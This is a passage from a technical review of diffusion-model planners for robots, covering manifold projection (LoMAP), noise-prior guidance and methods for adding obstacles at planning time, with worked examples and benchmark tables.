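The sampler uses only gradients, so the difference in slope matters more than the difference in value. Let $b$ be the probability of route B. The network's output is $5b$, whose slope is always 5. The exact quantity is $\log(1 + 147.4\,b)$, whose slope is 128 at $b = 0.001$ and 2 at $b = 0.5$. The learned guidance is therefore about 26 times too weak when route B is rare and 2.5 times too strong when the two routes are balanced. Multiplying it by a fixed guidance strength can't correct both errors.

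### The guidance gap

Lee and Choi define the guidance gap as the distance between the two gradients:

$$\Delta(\tau^i) = \left\|\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right] - \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i\right]\right\|$$

They state that if the return is not constant, some noisy trajectory $\tau^i$ has a gap of at least

$$\Delta(\tau^i) \ge \frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}$$

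where $d$ is the number of entries in the trajectory and $c$ does not depend on $d$. They conclude that guidance becomes less accurate as plans get longer and robots get more joints.

The statement concerns only one noisy trajectory, which can be chosen to suit the proof. A sampler might never come near that trajectory, and the bound implies nothing about the typical gap.

The proof also seems to contain a mistake. It assumes that the clean trajectories behind $\tau^i$ follow a Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the recordings, and then derives the gap's growth from the length of a single noise vector, which is about $\sqrt{d}$. But the gap is the length of a weighted average of noise vectors, which largely cancel each other out.

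A return that is linear in the trajectory, such as the robot's final x-coordinate, is a counterexample. Under the proof's Gaussian, this return has a fixed variance $s^2$, and the exact quantity equals the average return plus $s^2/2$. Since $s^2/2$ is constant, the two have the same gradient, and the gap is zero in any number of dimensions.

The $\sqrt{d}$ growth is still plausible for some returns. If a return sums many separate, nonlinear terms, and each trajectory entry contributes a gradient error of size $g$, the total error has length $g\sqrt{d}$. But the random noise in each denoising step also grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so the error doesn't grow relative to the noise.

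A guidance error can leave the plan on the manifold. For example, pushing too hard along a corridor may only produce a different valid route. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) prove a condition under which the push moves a plan away from the manifold. The outward part of the push must exceed the strongest possible pull of the learned score, by a margin that is larger close to the manifold. The expected squared distance from the manifold then increases if the steps are small enough. They study pushes from safety costs, but the proof applies to any push.

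### Wall crossings without reward guidance

Lee and Choi attribute infeasible plans mainly to inaccurate guidance. Their main evidence is the wall-crossing test in Maze2D, but that test probably used no reward guidance.

The planner received only a start and a goal. For such tasks, *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* describes ordinary sampling with the start and goal pinned and no return gradient. Lee and Choi list the guidance strengths they tried for AntMaze and the walking robots but none for Maze2D, and they don't explicitly say that the Maze2D tests were unguided.

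If they were, the guidance gap can't explain the wall crossings. Pinning and denoiser errors are more likely causes, as in the two-corridor example, where plans jumped through the wall without any reward. LoMAP still reduced the number of pairs with wall crossings, so projection can apparently correct errors unrelated to guidance.

### How LoMAP works

At each noise level where it is active, LoMAP does the following:

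1. Take an ordinary denoising step, with guidance if the task has a reward. This gives a noisy plan $\tau^{i-1}$.
2. Run the denoiser on $\tau^{i-1}$ to estimate the clean plan behind it.
3. Retrieve the $k$ recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. Lee and Choi tried 5, 10 and 20.
4. Add random noise to these neighbours to bring them to the same noise level as the plan.
5. Find the main directions in which the noisy neighbours vary, using principal component analysis (PCA). Keep enough perpendicular directions to account for 99% of the variance, and store them as the columns of a matrix $U$.
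6. Replace the plan with its projection, $\tau^{i-1} \leftarrow UU^\top\tau^{i-1}$.
7. Pin the first state to the robot's actual state.

A two-dimensional case shows what the projection does. Suppose the plan is the point (3, 1) and PCA finds one main direction, (1, 1). The unit vector in that direction is $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the projection is

$$(u^\top z)\,u = \frac{3 + 1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2)$$

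The projection removes the component (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the main direction. In a maze, the removed component would ideally contain the detour through the wall.

LoMAP assumes that the neighbours vary only in valid ways. If they pass an obstacle on both sides, the subspace also contains their average, so the projection does not move a plan that runs through the obstacle. The method therefore works best once the plan and all its neighbours pass the obstacle on the same side.

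Step 3 treats each trajectory as a long vector and measures similarity by the angle between two vectors, ignoring their lengths. If the origin is at the centre of the map, a small loop around it and a loop twice as large count as identical, even if a wall separates them. Lee and Choi acknowledge that this measure may not suit very high-dimensional states, such as camera images.

### Centring, noise and cost

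The formula in step 6 projects onto a subspace through the origin. PCA usually subtracts the data mean first, in which case the projection has to subtract it too and add it back afterwards. Lee and Choi don't mention this centring in the main text or in their appendix on implementation.

Centring the projection on the neighbours' mean can change the result. Suppose the neighbours are (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), which lie on a line in the direction (1, 1) that doesn't pass through the origin. The uncentred formula moves the sample (3, 1) to (2, 2), which is off that line. Subtracting the mean (1, 3) from the sample leaves (2, −2), whose projection onto (1, 1) is zero. Adding the mean back gives (1, 3), which is on the line. *HDFlow* (Gireesh, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and writes it in the centred form, $\mu + UU^\top(z - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the neighbours. A LoMAP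 implementation should use this form if its PCA subtracts the mean.

Even with centring, the projection removes most of the plan's noise. In the larger Maze2D mazes, a plan has 256 time steps with six numbers each, or 1,536 numbers, so its noise has a length of about $39\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the noise variance. Ten neighbours span at most ten dimensions, which capture only about $3\sqrt{v}$ of it. The neighbours are noisy too, but if all ten contribute equally, averaging shortens their noise to about $12\sqrt{v}$.

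After projection, the denoiser receives a plan with roughly a third of the noise its training inputs had at that noise level. The plan lies well inside the thin shells where the denoiser was trained, so projection corrects one kind of unfamiliar input but creates another. This matters less near the end of sampling, when little noise remains.

This may be one reason LoMAP worked better when Lee and Choi applied it only in the middle and later stages. They suggest two others: early estimates of the clean plan favour common features of the data, which makes early projection less useful, and a trained model's denoising steps are least accurate at medium noise.

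Projection also takes computation. Searching a million recorded windows of 1,536 numbers each takes about 1.5 billion multiplications per query. Lee and Choi reduce this with an inverted file index, which groups the recordings into clusters beforehand and searches only the clusters closest to the query. With 1,000 equal clusters and ten searched, a query needs about 1% of the multiplications, but it can miss a true neighbour in a cluster the search skipped.

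Step 2 also requires another pass through the denoiser. Projecting at half of 256 denoising steps would add 128 passes, a 50% increase. Lee and Choi give no timings, so a team with a tight limit on planning time has to run its own.

### Fewer start-goal pairs with wall crossings

Lee and Choi compared LoMAP with three other ways to adjust sampling in the large Maze2D maze. The first, stochastic sampling, repeats several random steps at each noise level. The second represents the walls as spheres and follows the gradient of a penalty for entering them. The third gives the planner intermediate goals from a separately trained policy. The table shows the share of start-goal pairs with at least one wall-crossing plan.

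| Method | 10 plans per pair | 20 plans | 30 plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuser | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| Wall penalty | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| Intermediate goals | 43% | 46% | 49% |
| Stochastic sampling | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| LoMAP | 35% | 35% | 38% |

LoMAP did best, even though the wall penalty used a map and LoMAP did not. It also did better than restoration-gap guidance, an earlier method from *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) that steers towards plans the model can restore after adding noise to them. In example plots, restoration-gap guidance concentrated the plans on fewer routes than LoMAP did.

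These rates don't show that LoMAP produces fewer bad plans overall. LoMAP's rate barely rises as the number of plans grows, so the pairs that fail do so often. The earlier two-group model fits if 37% of pairs produce a bad plan 25% of the time and the rest never do. With those values, the model predicts rates of 35%, 37% and 37%, compared with the measured 35%, 35% and 38%. The average risk per plan is then about 9%, the same as the model gave for Diffuser.

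This estimate could change with sampling error, and it depends on repeated plans for a pair being independent. Still, LoMAP may mainly concentrate failures in fewer pairs. That would help a robot that makes many plans for pairs that never fail, but a robot that executes one plan for a random pair might crash about as often as before.

Lee and Choi also found higher realism scores with LoMAP in all three mazes, for example 1.47 compared with 1.36 in the large one. This is weak evidence because plans closer to the recordings score higher, and LoMAP moves plans towards the recordings.

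### Scores in mazes and on walking robots

The Maze2D scores improved most in the large maze. The table shows the results for a fixed goal and for a new random goal in each episode.

| Maze | Fixed goal: Diffuser | With LoMAP | Random goal: Diffuser | With LoMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-shaped | 113.9 | 126.0 | 128.9 | 133.1 |
| Medium | 121.5 | 131.0 | 127.2 | 129.1 |
| Large | 123.0 | 151.9 | 132.1 | 154.7 |

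LoMAP had the highest score on four of these six tasks. In the medium maze, earlier refinement methods scored slightly higher. The recordings also run between random goals, so the random goals don't make this an out-of-distribution test.

The walking-robot tasks are a better test of the original idea because the planner does follow a return gradient there. Across nine datasets, Lee and Choi raised Diffuser's average score from 77.5 to 82.8. The score on one dataset, for a one-legged hopping robot, rose from 74.3 to 93.7, which accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain.

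The plans also followed the simulator's dynamics more closely on all nine datasets, with errors 8% to 39% lower than Diffuser's. More accurate dynamics didn't always raise the score. For a two-legged walker trained on data from a half-trained controller, the error fell by 26% but the score rose only from 79.6 to 79.9.

### AntMaze and a disputed baseline

The largest gains came in AntMaze. Lee and Choi applied LoMAP to the high-level part of Hierarchical Diffuser, which proposes intermediate goals for the four-legged robot, and the average score over four tasks rose from 55.3 to 86.7. Adding LoMAP to the ordinary Diffuser raised its average from 13.3 to 34.2.

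The gain is less certain because *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) lists much higher scores for Hierarchical Diffuser on two of the same tasks. "Play" and "diverse" are the two kinds of dataset.

| AntMaze task | Baseline in Lee and Choi | Baseline in Ki and colleagues | With LoMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, play | 42.0 | not listed | 92.7 |
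| Large, play | 54.7 | not listed | 74.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 78.7 | 88.7 | 98.0 |
| Large, diverse | 46.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

On the two "diverse" tasks, LoMAP's average gain is 28 points over the lower baseline and 4 points over the higher one. The implementations may differ in ways that affect both the baseline and the version with LoMAP, so the fairest comparison is still to switch the projection on and off within one implementation, as Lee and Choi did. However, LoMAP might have much less to correct in a better-tuned planner.

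Gireesh and colleagues also tested projection on furniture assembly with HDFlow, a planner that generates a sequence of intermediate goals in a learned latent space, where short vectors represent camera images and robot states. HDFlow projects samples during the middle third of the denoising steps, using ten neighbours retrieved from successful demonstrations. Removing the projection lowered success from 92% to 84% on a table-leg task and from 68% to 57% on a lamp task.

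With 100 episodes per task, the standard errors of these differences are about 5 and 7 points, so neither result is conclusive on its own, though they agree. In both tests, the parts started within 1.5 cm of their usual positions, and the training data included demonstrations with the same variation. Gireesh and colleagues also tested the full planner with much larger changes in position, but didn't test it without projection under those conditions.

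### When the neighbours belong to another situation

LoMAP always returns $k$ neighbours, however poorly they match. If the robot starts in a corridor that no recording entered, all the neighbours come from other corridors. The projection then moves the plan towards routes that start somewhere else. Pinning puts the robot's real position back into the first column but leaves the second column unchanged, so the plan can begin with a jump.

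The two-corridor example shows the same problem with familiar states. The recordings are (−1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), and the pinned plan (−1, 1, 1) jumps through the wall once. If we ignore the noise, the neighbours vary only along the direction (1, 1, 1). Projecting the plan onto this direction replaces all three positions with their average, giving (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Pinning both ends again gives (−1, 1/3, 1), which is worse than the original plan because its middle state is inside the wall.

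Later denoising steps could smooth out such a jump. But if LoMAP is still active, the next projection removes any bend that the neighbours don't share, and the next pin brings the jump back. Switching off the projection for the last part of sampling could let the denoiser repair the start, if it has learned movements that begin there.

Projection also hinders stitching, where a plan follows one recording from A to B and then another from B to C. A point in LoMAP's subspace combines whole recordings with the same weights at every time step, but stitching requires the weights to change at B. Projecting short windows separately would allow this, but each window could then drift towards a different route.

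Lee and Choi don't test any of these situations. Their start-goal pairs come from mazes that the recordings cover well, and their walking robots perform familiar tasks. Their closest experiment pushes Diffuser towards rare routes in Maze2D, though the start, goal and maze are all still familiar. Diffuser then found shortcuts it had missed, but it also produced infeasible plans. LoMAP removed many of these in the plots shown.

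The LoMAP paper acknowledges that staying close to the recorded trajectories may prevent new behaviour. It suggests combining LoMAP with stitched or artificially generated trajectories, and names OGBench as a future test. Stitched data would help because the retrieval step could then find a complete route from A to C, even if the recordings cover only A to B and B to C separately. However, LoMAP would also treat a bad join in the stitched data as valid.

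The withheld-goal experiment of Yong and colleagues would be a good test of LoMAP. One could run the restricted Diffuser with and without it, count the plans that cross walls, and measure the largest jump between consecutive states. If LoMAP's projection makes these jumps larger, a planner should skip it when the nearest recording is unusually far away.

### Earlier projections in image generation

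The idea of projecting partly denoised samples came from image generation. Lee and Choi describe three methods there, which keep samples near the manifold in different ways:

- MCG (2022) addresses inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. It uses the estimated clean image to project the gradient that fits the measurements onto the data manifold.
- MPGD (2024) learns the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and projects samples onto the manifold's tangent directions. Its quality depends on the autoencoder, and robot datasets rarely come with a suitable one.
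- DSG (2024) replaces the random part of each denoising step with a deterministic move on a sphere, which allows much stronger guidance without leaving the region of normal noisy samples.

LoMAP replaces the autoencoder with neighbours from the recordings, so it works on any dataset without another network. DSG's sphere addresses the noise problem described above by keeping each step about as large as ordinary random noise. A planner might benefit from using the recordings to choose a direction and a sphere to keep the right amount of noise.

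None of this guarantees that a plan will reach its goal, as Ariadne's semicircle test showed for projected single states.

### Learning where to start sampling

Prior Guidance (Ki et al.) changes the random noise that sampling starts from, rather than steering the plan during denoising. It leaves the denoiser and the later steps unchanged.

This requires a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same initial noise $x_T$ into the same plan, $g_s(x_T)$, for a given robot state $s$. Some initial noise leads to good plans and some to poor ones. Ki and colleagues train a small network to output the mean and spread of a Gaussian, $p_\psi(x_T \mid s)$, that produces more of the good ones. It replaces the standard normal distribution $p$, and training maximises

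$$\mathbb{E}_{x_T \sim p_\psi}\left[V(g_s(x_T))\right] - \lambda\,D(p_\psi, p)$$

where $V$ estimates the return of a plan, $D$ measures how far the new noise distribution is from the standard one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the sampler maps each noise array to a different plan, $D$ also measures how far the distribution of plans has moved. It has a simple formula because both noise distributions are Gaussian, whereas the density of a diffusion model's plans is hard to compute.

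In the earlier example of an obstacle with routes at 1 and −1, the sign of the initial noise determines which route the plan takes. Shifting the mean of the noise from 0 to 1.5 raises the chance of the route at 1 from 50% to 93%. The finished plan still follows one of the two routes, because nothing pushed it towards the obstacle during sampling.

A shift does not necessarily make the initial noise unusual. For a plan of 600 numbers, a shift of length 5 raises the noise's typical length only from about 24.5 to about 25, which is within normal variation.

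Differentiating $V(g_s(x_T))$ through every denoising step would take a lot of computation. Ki and colleagues avoid this by training another network to predict the value of the finished plan directly from the initial noise. Average scores were almost the same with and without this shortcut.

Prior Guidance has been compared with generating many plans and choosing the one with the highest estimated return. Choosing this way is less reliable in unfamiliar regions, where the estimates can be far too high. In plots of the large Maze2D maze, a single sampled plan often missed the good routes, while choosing the best of 500 or 5,000 tended to select unrealistic plans with inflated estimates.

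With the same underlying planner, Prior Guidance raised the average score from 158.5 to 164.6 in Maze2D and from 79.9 to 83.4 in AntMaze. But in the large Maze2D maze the score fell from 197.6 to 195.2, and on one of the large AntMaze tasks it stayed at 76.0. Prior Guidance is also faster than choosing among many plans, because it generates only one per decision.

These numbers don't show whether Prior Guidance or LoMAP is better, because Prior Guidance started from a stronger planner and the two methods solve different problems. LoMAP is meant to repair a plan, while Prior Guidance chooses the initial noise and so can only select among plans the existing sampler can generate. It can't help if all of those plans for an unfamiliar start go through a wall.

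The network that chooses the noise can also fail in an unfamiliar state, because it learned only from recorded states. Ki and colleagues tested it on the standard D4RL tasks but not on withheld starts or goals. They also note that practical samplers use too few steps to map noise to plans exactly one-to-one.

Prior Guidance is also less flexible than Diffuser, which can follow the gradient of a new cost without retraining. Prior Guidance has to learn a new noise distribution whenever the reward changes, so it is poorly suited to a penalty that appears only at planning time, such as one for passing close to a person who has just entered the room.

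## Adding obstacles and other constraints at planning time

New obstacles often appear after training. For example, someone might leave a wine glass beside a drawer that a robot arm has to open, when no training recording has a glass there. Retraining for every such change would take too long, so the planner has to respect the constraint when it generates the plan. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) requires the plan to be safe, meaning that it satisfies the new constraint, and to remain likely under the learned model. The model contains what the robot learned about the task, so a plan that is unlikely under it might avoid the glass but miss the drawer handle.

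If $p(\tau)$ is the model's distribution and $C$ is the set of safe plans, the two requirements together describe the distribution

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \in C]}{P(C)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\tau \in C]$ is 1 for safe plans and 0 for unsafe ones, and $P(C)$ is the probability that an unconstrained plan is safe. Conditioning on safety removes the unsafe plans and keeps the relative probabilities of the safe ones. Sampling from the conditional distribution is hard when $P(C)$ is tiny. Many of the tests use policies that generate short action sequences, but the requirements are the same.

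### Why the nearest safe plan can be a bad one

Suppose two numbers describe each plan, and the model's plans form two clusters, centred on (−1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.18. A new obstacle rules out every plan within 0.55 of the left cluster's centre. A plan at (−1.1, 0) is now unsafe, and the nearest safe plan is (−0.65, 0). That safe plan is about three standard deviations from the left cluster's centre, and the density there is only 1% of the cluster's peak. The right cluster contains many safe and likely plans, but they are further from the original plan.

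Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a model on these two clusters and drew 500 plans, and 241 of them fell in the blocked one. Moving each of these 241 plans to the nearest safe point made them all safe, but none reached the other cluster, and the typical plan became about 35 times less probable. When they redrew unsafe plans instead, 92.5% ended up in the other cluster.

### Drawing plans until one is safe

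Rejection sampling redraws complete plans until one is safe, so its output follows $p(\tau \mid C)$ exactly. It needs $1/P(C)$ attempts on average. If one plan in 1,000 is safe, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing a safe one.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested rejection on a simulated arm that moves a cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from training. Even with up to 100 attempts per action sequence, the arm collided in 39% of runs. Each run needs many sequences, so occasional failures add up. If the planner has a 95% chance of finding a safe option for each of 20 sequences, it succeeds on all 20 only 36% of the time.

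### Choosing with a learned viability filter

Checking a plan for collisions can miss a problem that comes later. A humanoid might take four safe footsteps and end up where a fall is unavoidable. Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*, trained a network to estimate how long the humanoid will keep going if it starts with a given plan:

$$VF(s, \tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

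Each $r$ is 1 for a step without a failure and 0 from the first failure onward, and $\gamma$ is 0.75. Walking forever has a value of 4, while taking four more steps and then falling has a value of 2.73. At each step, a diffusion planner generates many plans of four footsteps, and the humanoid takes the first step of the plan with the highest value.

In one task, the filter received the positions and sizes of cylindrical obstacles, but the diffusion planner did not. With obstacles of 1.5 m radius, the planner alone never succeeded. Guidance with a distance penalty succeeded in 63% of episodes and the filter in 99%. The filter had also learned which footsteps the humanoid's walking controller could carry out, a constraint that the distance penalty does not include.

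A planner with a success rate of zero can still supply enough good plans, probably because the filter chooses again at every step. Each choice requires only a slight turn within four footsteps, which is much more probable than a whole route around the obstacle. Success stopped improving at about 50 plans per decision. Generating and scoring 100 plans took 0.105 seconds, compared with 0.387 seconds for one guided plan.

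The filter does need training on each type of obstacle. Ioannidis and colleagues let the humanoid practise with the cylinders, so they were new only to the diffusion planner. For 35 cm hurdles, a filter trained on previously collected walks raised success from 13% to 70%, and practising with the diffusion planner raised it to 83%.

### Correcting a plan after sampling

Projection moves a finished plan to the nearest safe one. It doesn't use the recordings, whereas LoMAP projects plans towards them. On the shelf task, projection reduced collisions from 80% of runs to 6%. However, the arm reached the cube in only 59% of runs, compared with 75% for the unconstrained policy, because many corrections moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles.

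Some methods project at every denoising step instead. Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, tested this on points in a ring, with a new constraint that permitted two separate regions, only one of which overlapped the ring. All the projected samples satisfied the constraint, but 31 of 64 lay far outside the training data. Some noisy samples started near the wrong region, and repeated projection kept them there.

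SafeDiffuser, an earlier planner, restricts each denoising step with a control barrier function, a condition for entering the safe set and staying there. In tests by Bhattacharya and colleagues, it succeeded in every run of a two-dimensional navigation task but in only 13% of runs of the robot-arm shelf task. Proving that the sampler meets a safety condition doesn't ensure that the arm will complete its task.

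A safety filter can also replace an unsafe plan. RAIL checks each action sequence and, if it might cause a collision, switches to a known safe backup manoeuvre, such as braking. This prevents collisions as long as the robot's model and the obstacle map are accurate, but the robot may spend most of its time braking.

### Gradients from a collision cost

In *Motion Planning Diffusion*, Carvalho, Le and colleagues (2024) introduced MPD, a planner that learns a distribution of arm movements and handles new obstacles by following the gradient of a collision cost as it removes noise. They argue that optimising a finished sample can carry it far from the learned distribution. When the gradient acts during denoising, later steps can pull the plan back towards that distribution.

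*Function-Space Diffusion for Motion Planning* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar guidance in FSD-MP, a planner that generates a continuous curve instead of a fixed number of points. The network learns only how the curve departs from the straight line between start and goal. That departure is always zero at both ends, so the plan begins exactly at the start and ends exactly at the goal without pinning.

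The test used four scenes with added obstacles and 100 plans for each of 120 start-goal pairs. The table gives the share of plans that were collision-free and, in brackets, the share of pairs with at least one collision-free plan. GPMP is a classical optimiser with no learned model.

| Scene | GPMP | MPD, separate points | MPD, smooth curves | FSD-MP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse 2D | 98% (100%) | 92% (100%) | 76% (100%) | 98% (100%) |
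| Dense 2D | 50% (92%) | 54% (89%) | 31% (83%) | 63% (92%) |
| Arm among spheres | 76% (92%) | 62% (89%) | 42% (87%) | 76% (97%) |
| Arm in a warehouse | 95% (99%) | 99% (99%) | 93% (97%) | 100% (100%) |

In the dense scene, 99.8% of FSD-MP's plans were free of collisions before the extra obstacles appeared. Afterwards, 63% were, and all 100 plans collided for 10 of the 120 pairs. GPMP matched FSD-MP's share of valid plans in two scenes, so a learned model isn't always an advantage when the obstacle geometry is known. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how likely the guided plans were under the model, so the second requirement remains untested.

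Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, measured both requirements. Their method, NUDGE, uses a signed distance field $\Phi$, a function that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle and is negative inside one. Spheres approximate the robot's body. If sphere $j$ has radius $r_j$ and its centre is at $c_j(t)$ at time $t$, the collision cost is

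$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_{t,j}\left[d_{\text{safe}} + r_j - \Phi(c_j(t))\right]_+^2$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is a safety margin and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With a margin of 5 cm, a 6 cm sphere centred 8 cm from an obstacle adds $3^2 = 9$ to the cost, and one centred 11 cm away adds nothing. At each guided denoising step, NUDGE:

1. estimates the clean action sequence,
2. converts it into joint positions and computes the cost,
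3. moves the estimate a small distance down the cost's gradient,
4. returns the result to the sampler, which continues from the next noise level.

### Measuring the distance from a known manifold

For their main test, Guo and Kavraki trained a diffusion policy on 21,760 recordings in which the tip of an arm moved over a sphere of radius 25 cm. The distance between the tip and the sphere therefore measures how far a method pushes the arm off the manifold. They added boxes as obstacles and ran every method on the same 200 episodes. An episode counts as a success if the arm reaches the goal without a collision.

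| Method | Success | Reached goal | Episodes with a collision | Average distance from sphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 37.0% | 82.0% | 54.0% | 2.78 cm |
| Correction after sampling | 25.0% | 29.0% | 14.5% | 4.84 cm |
| RAIL | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 2.73 cm |
| NUDGE, weak | 42.0% | 73.0% | 47.0% | 3.00 cm |
| NUDGE, medium | 66.5% | 73.0% | 10.0% | 2.86 cm |
| NUDGE, strong | 71.5% | 73.5% | 2.5% | 2.87 cm |

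Correcting finished action sequences did worse than ignoring the boxes. The correction and the policy often conflicted, so the arm oscillated or got stuck. Strong guidance removed nearly all the collisions and added only 0.09 cm to the average distance. The unguided policy was already off by 2.78 cm. Policies that learn a two-handed grasp from demonstrations similarly satisfy its constraints only roughly.

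However, even the furthest corner of any box was just inside the sphere's surface, because the boxes' sides were at most 12 cm long and their centres were within 8 cm of the sphere's centre along each axis. The gripper and arm could hit the boxes, but the tip never had to leave the surface to avoid them. A box that crossed the surface would be a harder test.

Guo and Kavraki also tested a large pretrained policy in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with spherical obstacles added. With one obstacle, NUDGE raised task success from 30% to 44%, and 41% of runs finished without any contact. With three obstacles, success rose from 4% to 13%. RAIL never touched an obstacle but completed only one of its 200 runs.

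In trials on a real arm, with a person moving a foam obstacle through the workspace, NUDGE completed 62 of 82 and the unguided policy completed 3 of 18. The obstacle's path varied from trial to trial, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Guidance added about 2.5 milliseconds per action sequence.

### Where gradients mislead

A collision cost makes sense only for a clean plan, so guidance evaluates it on the estimated clean plan, which is an average of possible clean plans. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that this average can be badly wrong for a robot arm. In their example, two sets of joint angles put the gripper at the same point, to within 0.02 mm, but averaging the angles moves it 31 cm away.

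They also bound the resulting error in the gradient:

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(\tau^0)] - \nabla L(\mathbb{E}[\tau^0])\right\| \le \frac{L_H}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tau^0)$$

Here $L$ is the cost, $L_H$ limits how quickly its curvature can change, and the expectations and covariance are over the clean plans that could have produced the noisy one. The bound is small when the cost is smooth or the noisy plan nearly determines the clean one. It does not help with an exact collision test, because the cost jumps at the obstacle's edge.

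In the two-dimensional navigation task, guidance succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs in three scenarios where most safe plans used one wide corridor. It succeeded in 15% and 7% of runs in two scenarios where the safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely took.

On the real arm, NUDGE guided only the last two of ten denoising steps. The estimates are more reliable by then, but the route is mostly fixed. Late guidance can probably shift a plan around the edge of an obstacle more easily than it can move it to the other side.

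### Projecting, adding noise and denoising again

CS-Pi, the method that Bhattacharya and colleagues propose, uses the nearest safe plan as a starting point for another sample:

1. Generate a plan with the unmodified model.
2. Find the nearest safe plan and the distance $\delta$ to it. If $\delta$ is almost zero, return the generated plan.
3. Mix the nearest safe plan with fresh noise. The plan has weight $n = k/(k+\delta)$ and the noise has weight $1-n$, where $k$ is a constant that the user sets.
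4. Denoise from that noise level and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, CS-Pi can execute the projection of the last plan. A larger $\delta$ adds more noise, so the model can change the plan more. If the denoising were an exact random draw, the next plan would follow the model's distribution multiplied by a Gaussian window of width $\delta/k$ near the projected plan.

In the two-cluster example, projection moved the plan by 0.45. With $k = 0.5$, the window is 0.9 wide. If the window is centred on the projected plan, the sample in each round has about a 13% chance of landing in the safe cluster. With $k = 10$, the window is only 0.045 wide, so switching clusters is practically impossible.

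In the CS-Pi paper's test on the two clusters, the method moved 86% of the blocked plans to the safe cluster. The table shows its results on the shelf, over 150 runs per method. Trust Sampling is a form of gradient guidance that limits its steps according to how reliable the estimate is.

| Method | Success without collision | Reached the cube | Runs with a collision | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
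| Unconstrained | 3% | 75% | 80% | 5 s |
| Gradient guidance | 32% | 32% | 1% | 22 s |
| Trust Sampling | 53% | 61% | 12% | 90 s |
| Projection | 55% | 59% | 6% | 49 s |
| CS-Pi | 81% | 85% | 3% | 76 s |

Four further evaluations of CS-Pi averaged 76%. This is probably a better estimate than 81%, and it is still well above the alternatives. CS-Pi's action sequences had a higher mean log-likelihood than the unconstrained policy's, but the medians were about equal (9.7 against 10.0), so a minority of very likely sequences raised the mean.

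CS-Pi's gain on the shelf seems to come from small repairs that make a corrected movement useful again. It probably didn't find many new routes, since noise made up only 0.6% of the mixture (the average first correction was 0.287 and $k$ was 50). With $k = 1$, which adds much more noise, the corrections hardly shrank from round to round, and success was 67%.

On a real robot arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and gradient guidance in 5. There were too few trials to tell whether CS-Pi is better than projection.

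### Sampling a plan together with its backup

A safety filter has to intervene often if the policy keeps proposing plans that no backup manoeuvre can make safe. Jung and colleagues avoid this by generating the plan $x$ and the backup $b$ together, from the distribution

$$p(x, b) \propto p(x)\,p(b)\,V(x, b)$$

where $V$ is zero if the backup would be unsafe after that plan and larger for better pairs. Their method, JM2D, fully denoises many candidate plans at every noise level, draws candidate backups and computes $V$ for every pair. The weighted average of these candidates sets the direction of the next denoising step. Gradient guidance averages the plans and then computes the cost, whereas JM2D computes $V$ on finished plans before averaging. It therefore needs no gradient, and $V$ can include a yes-or-no collision test.

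Jung and colleagues tested JM2D in a maze whose walls became thicker after training. RAIL and JM2D used the same kind of backup, and neither violated the safety constraint.

| Backup manoeuvre | RAIL: success | RAIL: steps with intervention | JM2D: success | JM2D: steps with intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate, then brake | 90% | 52% | 94% | 24% |
| Accelerate only right or up | 62% | 61% | 76% | 40% |
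| Accelerate only left or down | 60% | 72% | 88% | 47% |

With 50 runs per cell, the 4-point difference in the first row could be due to chance, but JM2D needed fewer interventions with every backup. Its advantage in success rate was larger when the backup was poor.

A version without a backup succeeded in 75% to 84% of trials in four scenes where an arm had to avoid added obstacles. DPCC, which projects noisy plans using an approximate dynamics model, did better in one scene (87% against 77%) but never succeeded in the most cluttered one. The quality of the candidates mattered a lot. JM2D succeeded in 32% to 47% of trials with one denoising step before the final estimate, and in 70% to 84% with ten.

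JM2D requires heavy computation. A sampler with $I$ noise levels normally runs the network $I$ times, but JM2D runs it $I(I+1)/2$ times. With the 25 levels that Jung and colleagues used on a real arm, this is 325 runs, each on a batch of 128 candidate plans.

### Training the model to respect the dynamics

Avoiding an obstacle is no use if the robot can't follow the new path. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, address this during training. They first fit a transition model $\hat T$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then add a penalty to the diffusion loss:

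$$L_{\text{tr}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left\|s_{t+1} - \hat T(s_t, a_t)\right\|^2\right]$$

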